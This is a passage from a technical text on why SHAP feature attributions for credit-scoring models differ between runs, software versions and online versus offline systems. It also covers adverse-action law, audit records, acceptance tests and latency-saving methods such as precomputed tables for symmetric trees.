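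*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports how much retraining alone changes the order of features. In one experiment, 50 models used the same training data with different seeds, and each model saw a random 80% of the rows at each training step. When every model had the same test cases, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order. The figure rose to 37% when the seed also changed the split between training and test data. Comparing global rankings calculated on different cases will therefore overestimate the effect of the seed alone.

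The seed makes no difference for some models. According to *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), a logistic regression with a standard (L2) penalty has a single best solution for given data and settings, so retraining gives the same model and the same SHAP values, if these are computed exactly. Boosted trees differ between seeds only if training uses a random sample of the rows or columns.

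Neural networks start from random parameters, and two of them can make the same decisions in different ways. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two deep models can assign every input to the same class and still have arbitrarily different slopes almost everywhere. Exact marginal SHAP values can't differ arbitrarily if the models' numerical outputs are close, but models that assign the same classes can have very different outputs. For example, two credit models could refuse the same applicant with probabilities of default of 55% and 95%, and then their SHAP values and base values could not all match.

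### Agreement without accuracy

Fixing the random seed is the simplest way to make runs agree. The program that reported 0.65 for debt instead of 0.75 will then report 0.65 every time. This lets an auditor reproduce the number on file, but it doesn't make the number more accurate.

In statistical terms, the expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\phi-\phi)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]-\phi\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi).$$

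Repeated runs with different seeds reveal the variance but not the squared bias, the first term on the right, because the bias is the same in every run. If the seed is fixed, repeated runs don't reveal the variance either.

K-means can bias SHAP explanations in a way that repeated runs don't reveal. It groups similar background rows into clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre, weighted by the number of rows. The centres change little between runs, so the explanations agree, but the model's output for a centre generally differs from its average output over the rows in that cluster.

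For example, suppose a model adds ten points when debt exceeds 40% of income, and the background data consists of four people with debt at 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Their average output is 2.5. An applicant at 50% scores ten, so the SHAP value for debt is 7.5. If k-means forms a single cluster, its centre is at 30%, where the output is zero, and the SHAP value becomes 10. Every run will give 10, so repeating the calculation would not reveal the error. Using more clusters would reduce it.

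Hwang and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, k-means backgrounds gave the most repeatable explanations, but in many settings these were further from the full-background result than other methods' explanations. They also tested "compress then explain", which selects rows that represent the full data well. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0% of comparisons. On the two smaller datasets, it did slightly worse than random rows.

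### Reliability scores

Several recent papers propose a single number for the reliability of explanations. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes the Explanation Reliability Index, a score of $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between explanations before and after a small change. Its components cover noise in the input, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data and successive points in time. None of them compares repeated explanations of the same model and input. Only the component for model updates measures any of the variation discussed here, since it can compare models retrained with different seeds.

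With ordinary distances, the index depends on the units. A change of 0.05 in probability gives a score of 0.95, but the same change expressed as five percentage points gives 0.17. The paper acknowledges that a program that returns the same explanation for every input gets a perfect score. A high score therefore cannot establish that an explanation is accurate or useful.

Some published results are hard to accept. On a physical activity dataset, the distance for SHAP under model updates is −0.2885. A distance cannot be negative, and this one would give a score of 1.41 on a scale that ends at 1. On brain recordings, random attributions have a smaller distance over time than SHAP (0.0042 against 0.0121), and therefore a better score. The index is not a sound basis for choosing between explanation methods until someone explains these figures.

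*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes an Explanation Reliability Score, which measures agreement between different models that make the same predictions rather than between repeated runs. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) propose a measure that uses repeated runs. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs per dataset and estimated the distribution of every feature's score. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all sufficiently separate from one another.

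On two of the four datasets, SHAP gave practically identical values in every run. This does not contradict Hwang and colleagues, because the background rows were evidently not redrawn between runs; redrawing them would have produced visible differences. On the other two datasets, the distributions overlapped more, but SHAP was still generally more stable than LIME.

Their measure compares the features' distributions separately, which can make a ranking look less certain than it is. In the loan example, the missed payment's SHAP value exceeds debt's by twice the share of background rows with high debt only, so it can never be lower, whichever rows the program draws. Yet with 16 random rows, the two distributions overlap, and the measure gives a separation of about 0.9 instead of 1.

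### Larger samples, pairs and intervals

Using more background rows reduces the disagreement without introducing a bias. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of comparisons with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. The improvement was not steady at every intermediate size on every dataset, and the computation is slow. With 100 rows, 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. Yuan and colleagues note that computation time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so 1,600 rows would take more than two and a half minutes per explanation. They suggest timing a small background first to find out how many rows are practical. A lender with a tree ensemble can avoid much of this computation by using interventional TreeSHAP.

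*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) proposed paired sampling, which makes better use of each coalition. Whenever the program draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, the set of features the coalition lacks. In the glove game, the three single owners alone gave the wrong shares, but adding their complements, the three pairs, gives the exact shares.

*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) attributes the gain from pairing each coalition with its complement to a negative correlation between their values. If a coalition has a high value because it contains an influential feature, its complement lacks that feature and tends to have a lower value, so the errors partly cancel. Covert and Lee prove that, under a condition on the value function, pairing lowers the variance of a modified Kernel SHAP even after counting the extra evaluations. They found a similar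 reduction for the standard version in experiments. Pairing does not reduce the variation from background rows.

A program can also report an interval with each SHAP value. *Shapley Values* (2025), an analysis of paired sampling, gives a basis for such intervals by showing that the estimates approach a normal distribution as the number of sampled coalitions grows. But the intervals cover only the error from sampling coalitions. In the run with ten orders, the missed payment's SHAP value was 1.85 with a standard error of about 0.08, for a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 2.0. That interval contains 1.75, the exact value against the four past applicants, but not 1.25, the value against the eight. To include the uncertainty from the background rows, the program has to redraw them as well.

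*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a table that lists each feature's mean absolute SHAP value next to a confidence interval. The interval is for the feature's coefficient in a linear regression fitted to the model's outputs, not for the SHAP value. It also does not account for the use of the SHAP ranking to select the regression's features.

A count of how often each feature appears among the main reasons may be more useful than an interval for each feature, since lenders often report only those reasons. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting this count over five runs and treating a feature as stable if it is in the top three in at least four of them. They present the cut-off as an illustration, and five runs are too few for it to be reliable. A feature that is in the top three in 70% of all possible runs would pass the test 53% of the time. With 50 runs and a cut-off of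 40, it would pass only 8% of the time.

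## What must match between offline and online explanations

Suppose the refused applicant complains, and an auditor has to check the reason the website gave. On the day of the application, the live system combined the application form with a credit file and turned them into a row of features for the model. The lender's rules turned the model's score into a refusal. An explainer then computed SHAP values, and a table of standard phrases turned the largest one into the sentence on the screen. Six months later, the auditor takes the applicant's data from a database, loads a saved copy of the model and runs an explainer in a batch job.

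Exact SHAP values depend only on the model, the feature values, the value function, the background data, the output being explained and the grouping of columns into players. If all of these match offline and online, the exact values match too. The computed values can still differ because of software settings, random draws, software versions and arithmetic.

| What must match | How it can differ | What can happen to the explanation |
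|---|---|---|
| Model version | The auditor loads a retrained model | The shares change, even if this applicant's score does not |
| Feature values and preprocessing | The database holds a corrected value, or fills gaps differently | The score and the shares change |
| Value function | One program uses marginal averages and the other is path-dependent | Credit moves between dependent features |
| Background data | One program uses existing customers and the other uses website visitors | The base value and the shares change, but the score does not |
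| Output scale | One program explains log-odds and the other explains probabilities | The units change, and sometimes the ranking |
| Feature grouping | One program reports each encoded column separately | One large reason becomes several small ones |
| Algorithm settings | One program samples fewer coalitions or takes a shortcut | The approximation error changes |
| Random state | The programs use different seeds | Estimates vary from run to run |
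| Software version | An update fixes a fault or changes a default | Anything from the units to the values can change |
| Numerical precision | One system uses 32-bit numbers and the other 64-bit | Usually only the last digits change, but an input close to a split can take another branch |

### Two backgrounds and one prediction

A linear model shows how much the background data alone can change. Suppose a model adds three points for each missed payment, $a$, and two points for each existing loan, $b$:

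$$f=3a+2b.$$

An applicant with two missed payments and three loans scores 12. The auditor compares this applicant with existing customers, who average no missed payments and one loan. The website compares the applicant with its recent visitors, who average one missed payment and no loans. Each feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background mean.

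| | Auditor, means (0, 1) | Website, means (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 2 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 3 × (2 − 0) = 6 | 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 |
| Loans | 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 | 2 × (3 − 0) = 6 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Both explanations pass a local-accuracy check, although the leading feature is missed payments in one and loans in the other. The check cannot detect this difference because any change in the base value is offset by an equal and opposite change in the sum of the shares. From the auditor's background to the website's, the base value rises by 1, the share of missed payments falls by 3 and the share of loans rises by 2.

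The auditor could find this mismatch by comparing the base values, but other mismatches can leave the base values equal. If the website's visitors averaged two-thirds of a missed payment and no loans, the base value would be 2, the same as the auditor's, and the shares would be 4 and 6. The leading feature would still differ from the auditor's, so the auditor needs the background rows themselves.

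Software defaults can easily give online and offline explanations different backgrounds. According to AWS's *ClarifyShapConfig*, a live endpoint that uses SageMaker Clarify must have a baseline, AWS's term for the background data, but a batch job can run without one. If a batch job has no baseline, Clarify creates one by clustering the job's input dataset, according to AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*. If an auditor submits a month of refusals without a baseline, the job will therefore compare each refused applicant with other refused applicants. High debt might then receive a small attribution because most of them have it. The service is still in use but no longer accepts new customers, according to AWS's *Analysis Configuration Files*.

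The SHAP package for Python uses at most 100 background rows by default, so a lender who supplies 50,000 will get an explanation based on a subsample unless someone raises the limit. Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, added a log message for when this happens, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

### Which value function the software picks

For tree models, the presence of background data can also determine the value function. Since version 0.47, TreeExplainer has defaulted to an "auto" setting, which, according to the SHAP documentation, uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. A developer might supply background data in a notebook, while the engineer who builds the live service leaves it out to keep the service small. They would then call the same function on the same model but use different value functions,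 and no error would appear.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a feature's sign. In Liu and colleagues' example with two matching features, one feature had a value of 1.5 with the interventional version and −1.25 with the path-dependent version. Such a feature would count against the applicant in the notebook but in their favour on the website.

shapiq, another Python package, also has a class called TreeExplainer, but it is path-dependent by default. The machine-learning platform H2O returns path-dependent TreeSHAP values by default and marginal values if the user supplies a background table. It can also return a separate baseline explanation for each background row. Two teams that both report using TreeSHAP may therefore have used different value functions. The simplest precaution is to specify the value function in the code instead of relying on a default.

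### Training-serving skew

Now suppose the website and the auditor both use the existing customers as background data, with means of (0, 1). This time the live system received one missed payment instead of two, because the credit agency added the second one a week after the decision.

| | Live system, input (1, 3) | Auditor, input (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 2 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 6 |
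| Loans | 4 | 4 |
| Score | 9 | 12 |

This is training-serving skew, a difference between the feature values prepared for training or analysis and those the live system receives. If the lender refuses anyone with more than eight points, the decision is the same for both inputs, but the leading feature is loans in the live explanation and missed payments in the auditor's. Each explanation adds up to its own score, so both again pass a local-accuracy check.

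Comparing the scores, 9 and 12, would reveal the problem here, but two errors can cancel, so equal scores don't prove that the inputs were equal. For example, an applicant with no missed payments and six loans also scores 12 with the same base value of 2, but the shares are 0 and 10.

Skew can also arise when the facts are the same. The live service might replace a missing income with zero, while the offline program replaces it with the average income. It is safer to save the row exactly as the model received it, after all preparation, and to explain that row. Saving the application form does not solve the problem, because the offline program still has to turn the form into features.

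If the live value was wrong, the auditor should still explain the original row first, because that is the row the lender used to refuse the applicant. A second explanation, for the corrected row, shows how the model would have treated accurate data. The auditor should keep the two explanations separate, since an explanation of the corrected row cannot justify a decision based on the original one.

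In DataRobot's time series models, a row's SHAP values depend on its position in the sequence, so two rows that differ only in date can have different SHAP values. Anyone recomputing an explanation for a row therefore needs the rest of the series as well.

### Log-odds and probabilities

A model that works in log-odds converts its total, $z$, into a probability with a formula that is not linear:

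$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The same step in log-odds changes the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. For example, a step of 4.7 in log-odds raises the probability from 0.1% to about 10%, and a further step of only 2.2 raises it to about 50%.

Multiplying SHAP values computed in log-odds by one factor, so that they add up to the difference in probability, generally doesn't give the SHAP values for probability, and it can rank the features differently. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 50% probability of default, and the background data has three rows. The first row differs from the applicant only in debt, and its probability is 0.1%. The other two differ only in the missed payment, and each has a probability of 10%. For each row, the feature that differs gets the whole difference in output, and a feature's SHAP value is its average over the three rows. Debt therefore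 has the larger SHAP value in log-odds (2.30 versus 1.46), but the missed payment has the larger one in probability (26.7 versus 16.6 percentage points).

| Calculation | Debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values in log-odds | 2.302 | 1.465 | 3.767 |
| The same values, rescaled to probability | 26.5 points | 16.8 points | 43.3 points |
| SHAP values computed for the probability | 16.6 points | 26.7 points | 43.3 points |

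Rescaling the log-odds values cannot change their ranking, so debt stays first. But when the program computes SHAP values for the probability itself, the missed payment comes first. Debt's large share in log-odds comes entirely from the single row with very low risk, and in probability that row is only ten points below the other two. The log-odds and probability SHAP values are each correct for their own output. The rescaled values have the right total but are not SHAP values for either.

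Converting the base value from log-odds to a probability doesn't give the base value for probability explanations either. The average log-odds of the three background rows is −3.767, which corresponds to a probability of 2.3%, but their average probability is 6.7%.

Some tools offer the shortcut anyway. H2O has an option that scales the contributions linearly so that they add up to the prediction, but according to its manual the results are only approximate SHAP values. Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module* describes a similar option, which approximately scales log-odds values to probabilities. The SHAP package can explain the probability directly, but for tree models it can do so only with the interventional version, so a live service that uses the path-dependent version for speed cannot use this option.

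The default scale also varies between models. In the same package, explanations of XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers are in log-odds by default, while those of scikit-learn's random forests are in probabilities. In DataRobot, the scale depends on which explainer the product selects for the model. When that scale is log-odds, the programming interface also gives the base value in log-odds, but the on-screen chart shows it on the prediction's scale, so anyone using the chart to check the sum has to convert the base value to log-odds first.

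AWS's documentation is inconsistent about how the logit option affects the units of SHAP values. For batch jobs, it says that turning the option on gives SHAP values in log-odds. For live endpoints, it says that turning the option on uses the logit function, while turning it off gives log-odds units. A lender can check which units are in use by adding the base value and the SHAP values for one applicant and seeing whether the total equals the model's predicted probability or its log-odds.

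The decision may also depend on steps after the model. DataRobot lets users add a fixed offset to the model's output, multiply the result by an exposure (such as the length of an insurance policy) and cap the prediction. It computes SHAP values as if every offset were zero and every exposure were one. Anyone comparing the explanation with the final score would have to apply these steps before concluding that the numbers don't match.

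### One variable or several columns

Models often represent a category such as employment type as several yes-or-no columns, a format called one-hot encoding. An explainer can report a SHAP value for each column or add them into one value for the whole variable. This choice can change which variable ranks first. If three employment columns have SHAP values of 0.5 each and debt has 1, debt ranks first when the explainer reports the columns separately, but employment ranks first, with 1.5, when it adds them.

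The explainer from Seldon, a company that makes tools for running models, can add up the columns of each category in this way. H2O users choose between the "original" format, which gives one value per encoded column, and the "compact" format, which gives one per variable. An older H2O manual lists "original" first among the options, while the manual for version 3.44 lists "compact" first. R functions usually treat the first option as the default, but the text of both manuals gives "original" as the default. A lender that upgraded without setting the format could therefore get explanations with a different number of columns.

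Adding up the columns' SHAP values can give a different total from treating the variable as one player, just as merging the owners of left-hand gloves in the glove game changes their total. With separate columns, a marginal calculation can also create an applicant who is both employed and retired. A lender should choose the players before computing the SHAP values and use the same ones online and offline.

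### Software versions and settings

An auditor with the right model, row and background data can still get different numbers from a different version of the software, and the maintainers' records contain several examples. In March 2025, version 0.47.1 of the SHAP package fixed an error that appeared with newer versions of scikit-learn and produced wrong SHAP values for tree models on data with missing values. Version 0.52.0 changed the GPU explainer so that missing values follow the same branch as in the original XGBoost model. Before that fix, a lender could have got different explanations for the same applicant from a CPU and a GPU. The notes for a pre-release, 0.53.0rc0, list new tests that CPU and GPU results match for categorical features.

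A change of format can be just as harmful. Until version 0.45, the package returned a list for a model with several outputs, with one table of SHAP values per output. It now returns a single array whose first index is the applicant. Python counts from zero, so a script that reads item 1 used to get every applicant's SHAP values for the second class, such as "will default". After the upgrade, it gets the second applicant's SHAP values for both classes.

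TreeExplainer's "approximate" option replaces the SHAP method with Saabas's, which lacks the consistency property. Another option limits the number of trees, so the result may explain only part of the model. For live endpoints, AWS advises users to set a seed if they want a deterministic result.

The package's built-in check of local accuracy does not cover all of this. According to the SHAP documentation, it runs only when the explainer explains the model's raw output, such as log-odds, and users can turn it off. It is still worth leaving on because it can catch faults that change the total.

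Auditors need the software versions that the live system used, including their bugs, to reproduce a recorded explanation, but they may need a newer version to check whether it was correct. The maintainers of the SHAP package warn that they may not fix bugs that affect older versions of its dependencies, so a fix may not reach the original environment. Running both versions lets auditors distinguish a software fault from a difference in the data.

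### Precision and frameworks

Two systems may round the same number differently. *Float precision at split boundaries*, a guide for R users, explains that XGBoost stores numbers in 32 bits, whereas R and most databases use more. Rounding usually changes only the last digits, but a decision tree can turn a tiny difference in its input into a large difference in its output.

Suppose a tree adds ten points unless the applicant's ratio of debt to income is below 0.4. XGBoost stores this threshold as the closest 32-bit number, which is about 0.400000006. It rounds an applicant's ratio of exactly 0.4 to the same number, which is not below the threshold, so the applicant gets the ten points. If the lender copies the tree into a database that uses 64-bit numbers, the ratio stays almost exactly at 0.4, which is below the stored threshold, so the applicant does not get the points. The two scores differ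 by ten, and so do the sums of the SHAP values if the background is the same and none of its rows are on the boundary.

*ONNXExplainer* provides a measurement for neural networks. ONNX is a file format that allows a network built in one framework, such as TensorFlow, to run elsewhere. The researchers explained 500 images with four image-recognition networks, which had the same weights in both formats. They compared their own explainer with the SHAP package, counting two values $a$ and $b$ as equal if

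$$|a-b|<10^{-8}+10^{-5}\,|b|.$$

They also added the shortcuts from their explainer, which reuse intermediate results, to a TensorFlow version.

| Share of SHAP values that agreed | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet201 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX explainer and SHAP package | 99.5% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 82.6% |
| TensorFlow version with shortcuts and SHAP package | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 87.9% |
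| ONNX explainer with and without shortcuts | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.0% |

For EfficientNetB0, 12% of the values failed the test even though both programs ran in TensorFlow, so changing the framework is not the only cause of disagreement. The order of the arithmetic may be another, since it affects rounding.

The tolerance is so strict that a difference of 0.00001 in a SHAP value of 0.75 would count as a failure. When people compared pictures of the two sets of SHAP values, they judged more than 99% of the pairs to be equally good. But the researchers did not report the size of the largest differences or whether the most important features changed rank, which a lender would need to know. Both explainers use the same approximation to the Shapley value, so their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy.

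This was a laboratory test, and release notes list faults without counting the explanations they affected, so neither shows how often online and offline explanations disagree in deployed systems. A lender can only find out how often they disagree in its own system by testing it.

### What the law requires of reasons

American credit rules and EU law require lenders to give reasons or information about a decision, but neither requires SHAP.

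In the United States, Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. The lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and no principal reason may be left out. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. *SHAP in Practice*, a textbook chapter on credit models, cites a 2022 CFPB circular stating that these duties also apply to lenders that use complex algorithms. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a notice that identifies the reporting agency and tells the applicant about the right to a free copy of the report.

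These rules affect several of the choices above. A conditional value function can credit a feature the model does not use, and a lender that gave this feature as a reason would be citing a factor it had not scored. They also support explaining the row the live system received, even if it contained an error, because those are the facts the lender considered. The rules are more flexible about background data, since the official interpretation accepts comparisons with different groups of applicants. But a lender that gives one reason on its website and defends the refusal with another will struggle to show that the first was a principal reason.

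The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and entitles people subject to them to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case concerning Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this information must be an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. That is closer to running the model on changed inputs than to listing SHAP values.

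The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess consumers' creditworthiness as high-risk. According to *SHAP in Practice*, this classification brings duties of transparency, logging and monitoring, which SHAP alone does not fulfil. Article 86 also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the first of them to 2 December 2027.

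### A record for each explanation

The easiest way to make an offline explanation match the online one is to store the online one. An auditor who only reads the stored numbers cannot tell whether they were right, though, so the record should also contain everything needed to compute them again. For the refused applicant in the original loan example, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
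| Input | High debt and a missed payment, as the model received them |
| Model | Hash of the model file |
| Players | Debt; missed payment |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Background data | Hash of the file with the four past applicants |
| Output explained | Risk points, with no later adjustment |
| Score and base value | 3 and 0.5 |
| SHAP values | Missed payment 1.75, debt 0.75 |
| Program | Versions of the explainer and the packages it uses, all settings, seed and type of processor |
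| Reason given | The sentence on the website and the version of the phrase table |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash will almost certainly change, whereas a name such as "model_final" can stay the same. The lender must also keep the files, because nobody can recover a file from its hash. Background rows describe other people, so it makes sense to store them once, with restricted access, instead of copying them into every applicant's record.

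The record should list every setting, including those left at their defaults, since an update can change a default. The phrase table matters too, because two features may share a phrase, and a new version of the table could change the stated reason without changing any SHAP value. *SHAP in Practice* recommends choosing one background, documenting it and keeping it the same across model versions. It also lists questions that a lender's risk managers are likely to ask, including how the lender defined the baseline and which library version produced the values.

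### An acceptance test

Before a lender puts a new model or explainer into service, it can run the online and offline programs on the same applicants and compare the input rows, scores and base values, in that order, to help locate a fault. If the input rows differ, the cause is in the data or its preparation. If the rows match but the scores don't, the programs are running different models or rounding differently. If the scores match but the base values don't, the likely causes are the background data, the value function or the output scale. If all of these match but the SHAP values still differ, the lender can then look for the cause in the algorithm's settings or the software.

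Then come the SHAP values themselves. Let $\tau$ be the largest difference the lender will accept for any feature:

$$\left|\phi_i^{\text{online}}-\phi_i^{\text{offline}}\right|\le\tau.$$

If every feature passes, any feature with an online value larger than $\tau$ in size has the same sign offline. Any two features whose online values differ by more than $2\tau$ also keep their order. For the refused applicant, the values are 1.75 and 0.75, so any tolerance below 0.5 guarantees that the missed payment stays first. Many applicants have much closer values, as in this example with a tolerance of 0.02:

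| Feature | Online | Offline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.420 | 0.410 | 0.010 |
| Missed payment | 0.410 | 0.420 | 0.010 |
| Age of account | 0.008 | −0.006 | 0.014 |

All three values pass. The third changes sign, but it is too small to matter, so a test of signs should ignore values below the tolerance. The change in which reason ranks first is more serious, because if the lender gives only one reason, the website will list debt and the auditor's report will list the missed payment. The test should therefore also compare the final list of reasons, in the words the applicant would read.

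Typical applicants may never reveal a fault in the handling of missing values or a rounding problem at a split, so the test set should include applicants with missing values, applicants exactly on the model's thresholds and at least one from each category. If the explainer samples coalitions, the lender should also run it several times with different seeds to measure the sampling error, because a tolerance smaller than that error would make the test fail at random.

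The lender could treat features whose SHAP values are within $2\tau$ of each other as tied and give both as reasons. For a near-tie like the one between debt and the missed payment, the applicant would then read the same two reasons on the website and in the auditor's report. A tighter tolerance will not settle the order of these two features, since a slightly different background could reverse it again.

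## Producing explanations within a live system's time limit

A live system can compute a SHAP explanation together with the prediction, compute it shortly afterwards, retrieve a stored result, or run a second model trained to predict SHAP values. Each method's results can differ, for different reasons, from an offline reference, which is a slow, careful calculation for the same row, model, value function and background data.

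| Arrangement | Delay | What the lender stores | How the result can differ from the offline reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute with the prediction | The whole calculation | The explainer and its background data, alongside the model | Fewer background rows or coalitions, to save time |
| Compute shortly afterwards | None for the decision, seconds or more for the reasons | The exact row and model version, until the job runs | The job reads newer data or a newer model |
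| Retrieve a stored result | One lookup | A result for each input, or for each leaf of each tree | The result belongs to an older or different input |
| Predict the SHAP values | One run of the second model | The second model | Prediction errors, which vary between inputs |

### Delay and overhead

Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, measured how much time TreeSHAP adds to a prediction. Three models used 39 features to classify network traffic from internet-connected devices as harmless or an attack: a single decision tree, a random forest of 150 trees up to 20 splits deep, and an XGBoost model of 300 trees up to 8 splits deep. The table gives TreeSHAP's time for a whole batch on a PC, with the ratio of explanation time to prediction time in brackets.

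| Batch size | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 ms (25×) | 126 ms (9×) | 3.3 ms (12×) |
| 10 | 11.6 ms (216×) | 1.29 s (92×) | 9.5 ms (20×) |
| 100 | 113 ms (1,895×) | 13.1 s (680×) | 34.6 ms (51×) |
| 1,000 | 1.12 s (9,197×) | 132 s (5,371×) | 277 ms (209×) |
| 5,000 | 5.64 s (13,026×) | 701 s (28,217×) | 1.47 s (358×) |

For a single prediction, the random forest has the lowest ratio but the longest delay. The decision tree has the highest ratio only because its prediction takes 0.05 milliseconds, and nobody would notice the extra 1.3 milliseconds. A website's time limit applies to the absolute delay. The ratio helps estimate how much more computing a service needs if it explains every prediction, but it also rises whenever predictions get faster, even if explanations take as long as before.

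The ratios grow with batch size because batching speeds up prediction far more than it speeds up TreeSHAP. The forest takes 14 milliseconds to score one row and only 25 to score 5,000, but TreeSHAP takes about as long per row in a large batch as it does for a single row. For XGBoost, batching does cut TreeSHAP's time per row, from 3.3 milliseconds to 0.29. A lender that estimated its live delay from an overnight batch job would therefore underestimate it by a factor of 11.

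Tolay ran TreeSHAP only once on each batch of 5,000, and warns that times on a PC do not show how fast a small device at the edge of a network would be. A live service also adds time for the network and for waiting requests. Even so, a few milliseconds is short enough that a lender with a similar XGBoost model could compute the explanation with the prediction. The forest's 126 milliseconds may be acceptable for one applicant but too slow for a busy service.

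### Explaining later or less often

If the calculation is too slow, the website can show the decision at once and queue the explanation. The queued job can use the auditor's program and settings, so its result can match the offline reference exactly, provided the queue holds the row that the model received and the model's version.

The queue also needs enough computing capacity to keep up with incoming predictions. Tolay's forest allowed about seven explanations a second. If ten predictions a second arrived, about 10,300 requests for explanations would be waiting after an hour, and a new request would wait 24 minutes.

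A live system can reduce its load by explaining only some predictions. Tolay tested this on data with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases. Explaining only the predicted attacks halved the work, but it left every missed attack unexplained, because the model had classified those as harmless. Explaining only uncertain predictions, with attack probabilities between 40% and 60%, cut the work by more than 99.5% but covered almost none of the real attacks.

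A better rule was to explain every predicted attack and any other case whose attack probability exceeded a very low threshold, 0.65% for XGBoost. This covered 95% of the missed attacks and saved 23% of the work. At the dataset's natural proportions, where 95% of cases were attacks, the saving fell to 2.6%. Tolay projected these savings from measured speeds instead of timing the full runs.

A lender that explains only refusals will also have no explanation for an approved applicant who later defaults. To avoid this, the lender can store the rows of approved applicants and compute their explanations only if it needs them.

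### Tables computed in advance

A lender could also compute explanations overnight for its existing customers and retrieve each one when the customer applies. This works only if the customer's row of input data has not changed since, so the live system should compare the stored row with the one it has just scored. New applicants have no stored explanation.

For some tree models, a finite table computed in advance can supply the SHAP values for any applicant. CatBoost's trees are symmetric, meaning that every node at a given level uses the same split. An input's leaf therefore determines the outcome of every split in the tree, and all inputs in that leaf have the same marginal SHAP values. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* uses this property to compute the values once for each leaf of each tree. The live system then only has to find the applicant's leaf in each tree and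 add up the stored values.

If the lender's scoring model were one symmetric tree trained on the eight past applicants, the complete table would have four rows. The base value is 1.

| Leaf | Past applicants | Score | SHAP value, debt | SHAP value, missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 4 | 0 | −0.625 | −0.375 |
| High debt only | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 1 | −0.875 | 0.875 |
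| Both | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The calculation needs only the scores and the share of training rows in each leaf, both of which the trained model already contains. This method does not carry over directly to ordinary trees, where two inputs in the same leaf can have different marginal SHAP values because they may differ on a condition tested only in another branch.

For 1,000 symmetric trees of depth 6, the live step takes about 6,000 operations, compared with 6.4 million for interventional TreeSHAP with 100 background rows. The table holds about 384,000 numbers and takes roughly 280 million operations to prepare. These figures leave out constant factors. Preparation takes many more operations as depth increases, about 600 billion at depth 10, but the lender does this only once per model.

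The table moves the slow computation offline, and its values are still the exact marginal SHAP values with the whole training set as background data. An auditor who uses the same background data should get the same values, apart from rounding, but one who uses a sample of 100 rows will not.

Reusing the explanation of a similar input gives no such guarantee. Russo, Metta and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, do this for image classifiers with a method called POEM. Its explanations are not SHAP values but rules, example images and maps of the important pixels. In advance, POEM fits a small decision tree to the classifier's behaviour around each of several thousand images. When a new image arrives, it looks for the nearest stored image that meets three conditions:

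- the classifier puts both images in the same class;
- the new image lies within the region that the stored tree was fitted to;
- both images follow the same branch of that tree.

If no stored image qualifies, POEM runs the full calculation and stores the result. With 5,000 stored images, it found a match for 96% to 99% of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but for only 72% to 73% of handwritten letters, which have 26 classes instead of ten. Its average times of 13 to 51 seconds were much shorter than the 230 to 335 seconds of the older method it builds on, but still too long for a website.

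The averages also seem to leave out much of the time taken by failed matches. For one of the letter classifiers, 28% of the images had no match, and the full calculation takes about 299 seconds on average. Those images alone should have brought the average to 83 seconds, but Russo and colleagues report 51. Someone whose image has no match may have to wait about five minutes.

Two applicants in the same leaf of a symmetric tree have the same SHAP values for that tree, even if their incomes are very different. Copying SHAP values from a similar applicant would be riskier, because two similar applicants on opposite sides of a split can have very different scores, and their SHAP values must then add up to different totals.

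### FastSHAP

Large neural networks have no equivalent of TreeSHAP or its tables, and sampling methods run the network hundreds or thousands of times per explanation. FastSHAP (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to output all the SHAP values in a single run.

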